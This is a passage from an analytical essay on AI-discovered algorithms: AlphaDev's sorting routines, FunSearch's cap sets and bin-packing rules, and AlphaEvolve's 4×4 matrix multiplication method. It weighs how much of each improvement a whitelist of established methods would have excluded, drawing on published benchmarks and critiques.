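| Exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 | – | – | – |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 | – | – | – |
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 | 5.3% |
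| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 | 5.8% |

The latencies were measured with a processor clock-cycle counter on a large batch of random inputs. The instruction counts come from searches that rewarded short programs, and the latencies from searches that rewarded fast ones, so the instruction count and latency in a row may describe different programs.

For four items, AlphaDev only matched the known network. A modified version saved three, two and one instructions for six, seven and eight items respectively, but it also learned from correct programs that were longer than necessary.

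For fixed routines, fewer instructions meant less time. The correlation between length and latency was at least 0.98 for three to seven items. For routines that take up to four items, the correlation was −0.02. For those that take up to five, it was −0.68, meaning that longer programs tended to be faster. The variable routine's drop from 66 instructions to 37 is therefore a poor guide to its value, and it cut running time by only about 5%.

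### Where the 70% and the 1.7% came from

DeepMind announced that its routines made the library up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. Both figures compare the new library code with the old on LLVM's own benchmark. Justine found that the old code made its three comparisons with ordinary if-statements, which compilers tend to turn into branches, instead of using a branchless sorting network.

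In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues report sorting times for three processors and three number types. The time to sort five 32-bit integers on an Intel Skylake chip fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, a 71% reduction. Across all nine combinations of processor and number type, the time to sort five items fell by 59% to 79%.

The speed-up for four items was between 57% and 75%, even though AlphaDev had saved no instructions for that size. In Justine's translation of the library code, the four-item routine is five ordinary compare-and-swap steps, without the swap move. Removing branches must therefore account for the speed-up at four items, and probably for most of it at three and five.

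Programmers already knew this method. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) took quicksort, a standard way to sort long lists, and replaced its routine for short lists with branch-free code made from sorting networks. They reported significant speed-ups, which they attributed to conditional moves and to the processor's ability to run several instructions at once. A whitelist of methods from 2015 would have allowed most of the 70% speed-up.

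The 1.7% figure is for sorting 262,144 32-bit integers on an ARM chip. Across the nine combinations, results at that size ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower. The slowdown was for floating-point numbers on the Intel chip. The short routines do only a small part of the work in a long sort, so even a large improvement to them makes little difference.

A change to how the same library splits long lists had a larger effect. In *Modify std::sort*, nilayvaish (2022) used a method called BlockQuickSort and reported up to 50% better performance on numbers, though LLVM withdrew the change from release 16 in April 2023. In Justine's test, a simple quicksort sorted 255 megabytes a second with the new short routines and 275 without them. An earlier Google library, which sorts many numbers in parallel, reached 1,155 on the same computer.

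### What happened to the code in LLVM

The routines entered the library on 8 April 2022 (Klauser, 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*), over a year before DeepMind announced them. LLVM's review page described them as branchless functions generated by reinforcement learning and intended for integers. To sort five items, DeepMind supplied a 43-instruction routine instead of its shortest one because the longer routine translated into more efficient C++.

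In August 2024, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) merged the separate branchless functions into the ordinary ones. The maintainers reversed the change because it seemed to slow down sorting of small inputs. Klauser restored it on 30 October after noting that it had also fixed an earlier slowdown. LLVM's source code of January 2025 still contains the swap move, as a function that sorts three values when two are already in order.

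### Equal and better routines by other means

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three items. Their brute-force search covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days. Seven weeks after publication, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples, one with 14 instructions and a loop, and another with 15 instructions and no branches. The second turns the results of the three comparisons into a number and uses it to look up each value's position in a small table.

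Both use instructions or structures that the fixed-length search did not allow, so AlphaDev's whitelist of building blocks excluded shorter programs. The known network had 18 instructions and AlphaDev reached 17, but a search over a wider set could in principle have reached 15. In that case, the whitelist would have prevented two of the three possible instruction savings, or 67%. This figure only counts instructions, and Neri gives no running time for the 15-instruction routine. A wider choice of instructions might also have made the search too hard.

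Neri also wrote the ordinary three-item network in plain C, using expressions that a compiler can turn into conditional moves. AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer than this version, depending on the compiler and processor, even though the C version compiles to 18 instructions with recent compilers, one more than AlphaDev's. Neri thought somebody had very likely written the C version before.

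In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) replaced AlphaDev's neural networks with a systematic search on a notebook computer. The search merges partial programs that have the same effect and abandons any that have lost one of the input values. It found a shortest three-item routine in 97 milliseconds, compared with about six minutes for AlphaDev. For five items it took 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours.

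For three items, researchers listed all 5,602 shortest routines, confirming that 17 instructions is the minimum for a routine that uses only moves, compares and conditional moves. For four items, where AlphaDev had found no saving, a two-week search showed that no program of this kind could beat the standard network.

They then timed the three-item routines by themselves and inside two methods for sorting longer lists (quicksort and merge sort):

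| Three-item routine | By itself | In quicksort | In merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest found by enumeration | 5.8 ms | 759 ms | 1,223 ms |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 787 ms | 1,297 ms |
| Handwritten, with local variables and swaps | 6.6 ms | 778 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Handwritten, with branches | 27.7 ms | 829 ms | 1,362 ms |

The handwritten code in the third row, which the compiler optimised well, is about as fast as AlphaDev's. Both differ greatly in speed from the branching routine, at least when the routines run by themselves.

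The choice of instructions mattered more than the swap move. Some processor instructions directly return the smaller or larger of two numbers. The ordinary three-item network written with these took 5.29 milliseconds, less than any of the 5,602 shortest routines that use conditional moves. A search with the same instructions found a routine that took 4.57 milliseconds. AlphaDev could not have found either routine, because they use instructions from the group that handles several numbers at once, which its whitelist excluded. Mankowitz and colleagues noted that the library's sort did not support such instructions at the time.

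### Would a list of methods have excluded the swap move?

AlphaDev built all of its routines from its list of building blocks, since the search could output nothing else. A list of approved methods is harder to apply, because programmers had described removing redundant instructions in more than one way.

A compiler works from something like a whitelist of permitted rewrites, and that list would have excluded the swap move. According to Ullrich and Hack, standard compiler optimisations cannot remove the extra copy, because that requires reasoning about the minimum and maximum of several values.

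But programmers had also described superoptimisation, an automatic search for a shorter or faster program that does the same job. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a program that makes random changes to assembly code and tends to keep those that improve it. In one test, a standard compiler translated an obscure function literally, while STOKE found a simple version that used conditional moves. A list that permitted deleting any instruction with no effect on the output would have allowed the swap move but still excluded a complete reorganisation of the program.

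DeepMind ran a search close to the restricted one this test requires. Mankowitz and colleagues adapted STOKE's method to sorting and let it use the same instructions as AlphaDev. The adapted method failed when it started from an empty program. When it started from a known sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for sorting three, four and five items, and took less computing time. On that evidence, the share lost is 0, because a familiar method applied to a familiar program produced the whole improvement.

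The result depended on DeepMind's researchers tuning their version of STOKE extensively for sorting. When Ullrich and Hack tried the original STOKE on three items, also starting from a sorting network, it did not find a routine of the shortest length. A team that had superoptimisation on its list in 2021 might or might not have found the swap move.

The share lost is less clear when measured by running time. If the branching routine in the table is the previous best and the handwritten routine in the third row is the best that the list allowed, the share lost is about 0 for the routines by themselves, −21% in quicksort and 32% in merge sort. The differences are so small that the choice of test can change the sign. As with move 37, the total gain over the best conventional solution was too small to divide up reliably.

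### Is the variable routine a stronger case?

AlphaDev's routine for up to four items seems a better candidate, because its overall approach differs from the benchmark's. DeepMind's version of STOKE also produced slower routines than AlphaDev for up to three, four and five items, even when it started from a nearly optimal program.

The comparison between AlphaDev and the other search was uneven. AlphaDev could optimize directly for low latency. The other search looked for short programs and picked the fastest of those at the end, because timing a program after every change would have been too slow. For up to four or five items, short programs are not generally fast. AlphaDev may therefore have won because it had a better target, which a whitelist of methods would still have allowed.

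The plan was also old. Sorting the first three items and then putting the fourth in its place is insertion sort, which Codish and colleagues described in 2015 as the usual small-case method in standard libraries. Insertion sort also stops after three items if there are only three. LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* quotes AlphaDev's code alongside the library's ordinary four-item routine, which does the same thing with branches.

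A whitelist that contained only "check the length and call the matching network" would have excluded AlphaDev's variable routine, but one that included insertion sort would have allowed the plan. The routine is stronger evidence than the swap move that AlphaDev could find programs another search missed. It is a weaker example of an idea missing from the experts' list, because the swap move was at least not among the standard compiler rewrites. Nobody in these tests timed a handwritten routine that combined insertion sort with branchless code, so we don't know how much of the 5.3% would have been lost under a whitelist.

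AlphaDev also improved on human code for reading integers in Google's Protocol Buffer format. The format stores small integers in fewer bytes than large ones, and the top bit of each byte shows whether another byte follows. Programs that read it usually need one instruction to test this bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev found a single addition that does both, and its routine was about three times as fast as the human one for single values. But AlphaDev's routine also avoided the branches in the human one. Mankowitz and colleagues don't report a time for a branchless version without the new addition, so removing branches, a familiar method, may again account for most of the improvement.

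## FunSearch's cap sets and packing rules

FunSearch, a later DeepMind system and the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, uses a large language model to write programs in Python, whereas AlphaDev built them one processor instruction at a time. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch had found larger cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

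### Cap sets

In the card game Set, each card has four features, such as colour and number, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards form a "set" if, for each feature, they are all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no "set".

Mathematicians write each card as four numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and treat it as a point in four-dimensional space. Three points are on a line if their numbers in every position add up to a multiple of 3, which happens exactly when the three numbers are all alike or all different. The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points a cap set can have in n dimensions.

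In two dimensions, the nine points form a three-by-three grid. The lines are the three rows, the three columns and six diagonals. Some diagonals run off one edge and return at the opposite one, such as (0,1), (1,2), (2,0). The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (1,1), and adding any of the other four points outside the set would also complete a line.

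No other choice of five points works either. Each row is a line, so it can hold at most two of them, and the five must split 2, 2 and 1 among the rows. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row. One is the row itself, so the other four points must lie on the remaining three lines. At least two of them therefore share a line with the lone point, which puts three points on one line. The largest cap set in two dimensions therefore has 4 of the 9 points.

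The largest cap set has 9 points in three dimensions, 20 in four, 45 in five and 112 in six. When FunSearch appeared, nobody knew the maximum size for seven or more dimensions. Eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at about 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

Mathematicians usually built large cap sets by combining smaller ones. For example, pairing every point of a 112-point cap set in six dimensions with every point of a 4-point cap set in two dimensions gives a 448-point cap set in eight dimensions. A more elaborate combination gave 496 points, the best result before FunSearch.

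### The search

FunSearch starts from a program that people have written, in which one function is to be improved. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two high-scoring versions of the function from a database and puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third version with nothing under it.
2. The language model writes the third version.
3. An evaluator runs the whole program with the new function and measures the result, here the size of the cap set. It discards programs that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
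4. The new version joins the database with its score and can appear in later prompts.

FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without further training. A search took on the order of a million samples. The database held ten separate populations of programs. Every four hours, FunSearch deleted the worst five populations and restarted each with the best program from one of the other five, so that the search would not settle too early on one mediocre idea. It also favoured shorter programs when choosing what to put in a prompt.

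### What people fixed in advance

The human-written part is called the skeleton. For cap sets, it is a greedy procedure that sorts the points by priority and goes down the list, adding each point that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities, which initially gives every point 0.

The skeleton can in principle build any cap set that has no room for another point. A function that gave 1 to the set's members and 0 to all other points would make the procedure add every member first. But such a function might have to list hundreds of points, and FunSearch favours short programs, so the skeleton determines which cap sets are easy to find.

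Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept that a fixed skeleton may rule out some programs, but they found that it improved results overall because the model did not have to keep rewriting familiar code. They tested this on a related problem in which a perfect solution has 3,003 vectors. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the full system found a perfect solution in two of five runs. No run succeeded without the skeleton, when the model had to write code that listed all the vectors in order. No run succeeded when good programs were not fed back into the prompt, or when the system used a single population. One run succeeded with only one earlier program in the prompt. Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one, but removing the skeleton or the feedback also greatly lowered the average score.

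The team also replaced the language model with random edits drawn from a list of permitted operations, such as addition, logarithms and picking out the largest element. After more than 50 million programs, no run came closer than 240 vectors to a perfect solution, though this was still better than the team had expected. Writing the list was hard. The team wanted it to be broad enough to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but they kept finding operations they had left out, even though they already had those programs to work from.

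Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). He was surprised that the skeleton was so simple, and suggested making priorities depend on the points already chosen, or swapping points in and out of the set. The team had tried programs that used the current set in a more sophisticated way but got no better results, and they do not mention swaps.

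### 512 points, and a better bound

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous best. Only 4 of 140 runs reached it.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with the number of dimensions. A cap set of c points in n dimensions shows that the growth rate per dimension is at least the nth root of c. The 4-point set in two dimensions gives a lower bound of 2, and the 112-point set in six gives about 2.196. The new 512-point set gives only about 2.181, so it does not improve the bound.

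Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into cap sets with many dimensions. An admissible set is a list of vectors made of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the vectors have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in any order. For example, (0,0,2), (0,2,0) and (2,0,0) form an admissible set because their first entries are 0, 0 and 2. I(n, w) denotes a full-size admissible set, which has one vector for every possible choice of w non-zero positions among n entries.

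In 2022, Fred Tyrrell published the previous best lower bound on the growth rate, 2.2180. FunSearch found an I(12, 7) that raised it to 2.2184, and later sets raised it to 2.2194 and then 2.2202. All 15 runs in these searches beat the old bound. The total increase closed about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound of 2.756. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call it the largest improvement in 20 years, and add that the lower bound is still far from the upper bound.

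They also compared FunSearch with a standard solver, a program that looks for values of many yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. For each problem they ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each. Tyrrell had used the same approach, with extra conditions of his own to narrow the search. The results were:

| Method | I(9, 5) | I(10, 6) | I(11, 7) | I(12, 7) | I(15, 10) |
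|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | found | – | – | – | – |
| FunSearch | found | found | found | found | – |
| Solver with Tyrrell's conditions | found | found | found | – | – |
| FunSearch with the new symmetry | found | found | found | found | found |

The first two rows show that FunSearch handled larger problems without help. The last two are harder to interpret because they differ in both the search method and the extra condition. The comparison doesn't include a solver restricted to symmetric sets, which would have shown how much of the gain came from symmetry alone.

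### The symmetry in the program

The team found the symmetry by reading the program that produced I(12, 7). The first program was hard to follow, so they ran FunSearch again with a small reward for programs that gave high priorities only to vectors that ended up in the set. The new program was longer but clearer. It treated the 12 positions as four groups of three: positions 0, 4 and 8 formed one group, 1, 5 and 9 the next, and so on. Rotating the three entries within a group never changed a vector's priority.

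The set itself turned out to have the same property. Rotating the entries within any group turns each vector into one that is also in the set, so the set as a whole stays the same. The small example above has this symmetry too, since rotating (0,0,2) gives (2,0,0) and then (0,2,0).

Fewer than 1% of the full-size I(12, 7) sets are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch tends to find symmetric sets because they take less code to describe.

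They then wrote a new skeleton that could produce only symmetric sets. A group of three positions can hold 27 combinations of 0, 1 and 2, but seven patterns and their rotations are enough to build a symmetric set. For vectors of length 24, this cuts the number of candidates from about 282 billion to 5.8 million, before discarding those with the wrong number of non-zero entries. The smaller search produced the I(15, 10) set and a partial set of 237,984 vectors, which gave the bound of 2.2202.

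According to Davis, the symmetry was noticed by Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had helped prove the upper bound of 2.756. The paper, which Ellenberg co-authored, credits the observation only to "we". It describes the symmetry as a new insight into the problem, which the team could infer because they could inspect the code FunSearch produced. Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it.

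The team also learned about the structure of the 512-point set by rewriting it by hand as four groups of 128 points, each defined by which entries are zero and how many pairs of entries match. The result closely resembles the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions that Raymond Hill described in 1973.

### Davis's critique

Davis thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. *Technology Review* had written that DeepMind used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics", but the maximum size of a cap set in eight dimensions was still unknown. Romera-Paredes and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who once called the cap set problem "perhaps my favourite open question". Davis points out that Tao chiefly wanted to know whether cap sets can keep a fixed share of all points as the dimensions increase. Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had proved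 in 2017 that they cannot.

Davis also argues that the language model showed almost no mathematical understanding. He writes that it was never told what problem it was working on and only had to produce a third function resembling two others, so it could not have used even superhuman mathematical ability. He slightly overstates this, since the one-line description in the function's template mentions a cap set. But the prompt leaves out the greedy procedure, and the team believes that the model makes little use of the context.

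The model did contribute, because it was very good at proposing plausible variations, even if it did so without any understanding of their purpose. According to figures Davis obtained, the best run on the 3,003-vector problem came within 468 vectors of a perfect solution after 840 calls to the model. Random edits needed more than a million programs to get within 800.

The team reported four mathematical problems on which FunSearch did well, and Davis asks how many others they tried. The answer matters for any estimate of how often such discoveries occur.

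### Would a list have excluded the cap sets?

A whitelist of building blocks would have allowed every cap set, but a whitelist of methods would have excluded FunSearch's construction if it contained only the established technique of combining smaller cap sets, which Yves Edel and Jürgen Bierbrauer used in 2001. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that such methods "impose potentially suboptimal restrictions on the search space", which is close to the usual complaint about whitelists. The largest set known to be on the list had 496 points, so the list could have excluded the entire 16-point improvement, unless a 512-point set can also be built by combining smaller ones.

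The 512-point set resembles the Hill cap, which a 1991 textbook describes well enough for the team to have written it as a program. That program sorts points by their zeros and matching entries, much as the new construction does, so a list that included this approach might have allowed the 512-point set. But the textbook describes one set in six dimensions, and in 2023 the team still treated it as an open question whether such constructions work in higher dimensions. The approach was therefore probably not an established method, and the list would probably have excluded the 512-point set.

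The improvement in the bound on growth is easier to divide between listed and unlisted methods. The list would include admissible sets, which Edel used in 2004, and computer searches for them, which Tyrrell ran in 2022. It would not include the symmetry, because nobody had recorded it. FunSearch reached 2.2184 before anyone imposed the symmetry, but failed to find an I(15, 10) without it. On those figures, a list without the symmetry would have excluded 0.0018 of the 0.0022 improvement, or 82%.

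Here the list would have excluded a way of searching. Exchanging the 1s and 2s in a single position leaves a set admissible but generally destroys its symmetry, so some asymmetric sets give the same bound of 2.2202. The list would have allowed these sets, but FunSearch probably would not have found them, because the space was too large to search without the shortcut of considering only symmetric sets.

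The 82% also depends on the list staying fixed. The program that revealed the symmetry was searching for ordinary admissible sets, which the list allowed. The list's owners could have read the program, added the symmetry to the list and run the search again, which is essentially what the team did with its skeleton. This would have been safe because a computer can check whether a set is admissible, whoever proposed it. With that revision, the share lost would have been about 0.

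### Packing items into bins

The second result concerns online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before anyone knows what comes next. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The same problem arises when a computing cluster assigns jobs to machines.

The two usual rules are first fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit. Its skeleton puts each item in the bin with the highest score, and the language model writes the function that calculates the scores from the item's size and the room left in the bins.

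Romera-Paredes and colleagues trained one rule on items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, for bins of capacity 150, and another on sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling loads, for bins of capacity 100. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum:

| Test items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
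| 120, evenly spread | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 250, evenly spread | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| 500, evenly spread | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| 1,000, evenly spread | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000, Weibull | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 10,000, Weibull | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| 100,000, Weibull | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The team's explanation is that best fit leaves small gaps that no later item can fill. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 68 units free and another has 100. Best fit puts it in the first bin, and the remaining 18 units are wasted because the smallest item is 20. FunSearch's rules use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise they usually choose a roomier one, which in this example leaves 50 units that a later item may fill.

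Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the rules do. The rule for evenly spread sizes has 11 conditions, but several never affect the outcome. In effect, it puts an item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units of space, and otherwise in the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new bin if necessary. The Weibull rule was much harder to understand, partly because one line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could explain its behaviour only by experiment. They found that it avoids leaving gaps of less than about 20 units, a number that appears nowhere in the code. FunSearch's readable output had helped people understand the symmetry, but it did not help them understand this rule.

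### How well the rules generalise

The FunSearch team tested its rules on larger problems than those used in training, but with the same mix of item sizes. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tried FunSearch's rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets, along with two rules from a later system and five designed by people. Best fit, one of the human-designed rules, came first overall. FunSearch's rule for evenly spread item sizes came second, and a shorter FunSearch rule won outright on one dataset.

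The Weibull rule was the worst of the ten on every dataset. On average it used 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.9% for best fit. Sim and colleagues found that adjusting the numbers in the rules made little difference. But they confirmed the Weibull rule's large advantage on new problems with the original Weibull sizes.

*Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which introduced the later system, also found that FunSearch's rule did worse than both first fit and best fit with 1,000 items and a bin capacity of 500.

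The number of items also matters. Leaving room in a bin helps only if suitable items arrive later, and Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit beats the rule for evenly spread sizes when there are fewer than 90 items.

A whitelist containing only best fit would therefore have increased an operator's excess bin use by about 3 or 4 percentage points on large Weibull loads. It would also have protected an operator whose loads changed, because it would have excluded a rule that can use twice as many bins as necessary.

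### Would a list have excluded the packing rules?

The five hand-designed rules in Sim and colleagues' test date from a 1973 thesis. FunSearch's strategy is not among them or among the later rules with worst-case guarantees. Researchers had also been evolving packing rules automatically since 2006. Most of these rules only matched first fit or best fit, though some that kept a memory of earlier items beat best fit. FunSearch's skeleton did not allow for such a memory, so in this respect its search space was narrower than the list of methods.

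The test requires a later result obtained by ordinary methods, and Herrmann and Pallez provide one. Their rule has two adjustable numbers, a and b. It puts an item in the best-fitting bin if that would leave a gap of at most a, and otherwise in a bin that would have at least b left. They chose the numbers by trying many combinations, which took minutes on a laptop. For evenly spread item sizes, their rule used 2.71% fewer bins than best fit, while FunSearch's used about 2.0% fewer. If the list had included the two-number rule, the share lost would have been about −35%.

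But the rule fails the date check, because Herrmann and Pallez published it two years after FunSearch. They derived it from FunSearch's rules and acknowledge that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them. Without this rule on the list, nearly all of the improvement might count as outside it, depending on how well the older rules with a memory would have done on the same items.

That would probably overstate how much a real whitelist would have excluded. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described the item sizes as "well-studied distributions", but Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing in which the rule could use knowledge of these particular distributions. They think the most likely reason is that nobody considered the question important. An expert listing approved rules for bins of 150 and items of at least 20 might well have noticed that no item would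 fit in a gap of 18, and allowed rules that avoid leaving one. No such rule had been published because no one had needed one, so its absence is only weak evidence that experts would have left it off the list.

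## AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithm

In May 2025, DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and a complex number may include a multiple of i, the square root of −1. The standard method, from 1969, took 49 multiplications, so many people described the result as the first improvement in 56 years.

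### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. For 2×2 matrices A and B, the top right entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the product's four entries takes two multiplications, for a total of eight. The same method takes 64 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and n³ for n×n matrices.

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for 2×2 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his seven products as follows:

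- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The top right entry is p₁ + p₂, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms have opposite signs and cancel. The top left is p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆, the bottom left is p₃ + p₆, and the bottom right is p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃.

For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, since it saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But the a's and b's can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, we can divide each into four 2×2 blocks and apply Strassen's formulas to the blocks. This takes seven products of 2×2 matrices, each requiring seven multiplications, for a total of 49. With large blocks the extra additions matter little, because adding two n×n matrices takes only n² steps. The saving also grows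 with each further level of blocks, as Quanta Magazine (2022) explains.

Strassen's formulas work on blocks because they always keep the a's to the left of the b's. The order usually matters when multiplying matrices, unlike when multiplying numbers.

Doubling the matrix size multiplies the work by seven, so the number of multiplications grows as n to the power log₂7, or about 2.807. Mathematicians call the lowest possible exponent ω (omega). It cannot be less than 2, because just writing down the answer takes n² steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), even the 3×3 case isn't fully solved.

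### Tensor decomposition

Each of Strassen's products involves three lists of weights. For p₁, the first list gives a₁₁ a weight of 1 and every other a a weight of 0. The second gives b₁₂ a weight of 1 and b₂₂ a weight of −1. The third records which entries of the answer use p₁, namely the top right and bottom right. A method with r multiplications therefore consists of r sets of three lists, and it is correct if

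T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_r⊗v_r⊗w_r

T is a tensor, here a three-dimensional table that shows which products of an a and a b go into each entry of the answer. The lists u, v and w hold the weights, and ⊗ turns three lists into a three-dimensional table by multiplying every combination of one weight from each list. Finding such a sum is called tensor decomposition, and the goal is to use as few terms as possible.

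For 4×4 matrices, T has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. A method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights, which must give the right value in every cell. Finding such weights is very hard, but a computer can check them quickly and exactly, as it can with cap sets.

### AlphaTensor

DeepMind first worked on this problem with AlphaTensor, an extension of AlphaZero that it presented in *Nature* on 6 October 2022. AlphaTensor treats tensor decomposition as a single-player game. The game starts with T, each move subtracts one term of the sum, and the player tries to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible.

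AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Two copies of an unwanted term therefore cancel instead of adding up as they would in ordinary arithmetic. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* expected modulo 2 to allow "crazier algorithms" that work "by coincidence".

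People soon improved on some of AlphaTensor's results. It had found a way to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 96 multiplications, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, of Johannes Kepler University Linz, published a method that used 95. Researchers later found a 5×5 method that used 93 by requiring threefold symmetry, much as the FunSearch team had done with admissible sets. In ordinary arithmetic, multiplying 4×4 matrices still took 49 multiplications.

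### How AlphaEvolve found the algorithm

FunSearch improved one short function inside a fixed skeleton, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite most of a program. Otherwise the cycle of variation and scoring is much the same, and users typically supply the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

People still decide a lot in advance. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users write a plain-language description of the problem and an initial program, which is typically naive. The experts in that study spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

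AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. The initial program was a standard numerical search, which starts with random weights, measures how far the sum is from T, and repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The evaluator gave higher scores to versions of the program that succeeded with fewer multiplications, and one of the evolved versions found the weights. Such a search gives approximate values, such as 0.4999, so the last step is to round them and check that the rounded weights reproduce T exactly.

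The same approach reduced the number of multiplications for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63.

### What one multiplication is worth

The saving of one multiplication in 49 is about 2%, but it recurs at every level of blocks. The exponent falls from log₄49, or about 2.807, to log₄48, or about 2.792. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of 4×4 blocks:

| Method | Multiplications for 1,024×1,024 |
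|---|---|
| Row by column | 64⁵ ≈ 1,074 million |
| Strassen | 49⁵ ≈ 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve | 48⁵ ≈ 255 million |

AlphaEvolve's method therefore needs 9.8% fewer multiplications than Strassen's at this size.

Additions reduce the advantage. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) puts the total for an efficient version of the 48-multiplication method at about 8.19 × n^2.792 operations for n×n matrices. Shmuel Winograd's variant of Strassen's method, which uses 15 additions instead of 18, needs about 6 × n^2.807. On these figures, the newer method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a billion rows. Real programs switch to the ordinary method for small blocks, which would change the break-even size, but the comparison shows that a slightly lower exponent helps little at practical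 sizes.

Nobody is publicly known to use the algorithm in practice. In the thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* on a forum for the programming language Julia, one user predicted that it would save the industry billions. Others thought this was probably overstated and worried about rounding errors, which fast methods tend to make worse.

Dumas and colleagues addressed the rounding errors in 2026 with a variant that still uses 48 multiplications. Its theoretical error bound grows more slowly than Strassen's if a matrix's size is measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, with an exponent of 2.335 against 2.772. If size is measured by the largest entry, Strassen's bound is slightly better, with an exponent of 3.585 against 3.605. The more accurate variant needs about 20% more operations than the 8.19 version.

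### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

Researchers had improved on Strassen's exponent many times since 1969. Victor Pan published *Strassen's algorithm is not optimal* in 1978. A year later, Dario Bini and colleagues reached an exponent of 2.7799, lower than AlphaEvolve's 2.792. These methods save work only on large matrices, so they did not change the figure for 4×4 matrices.

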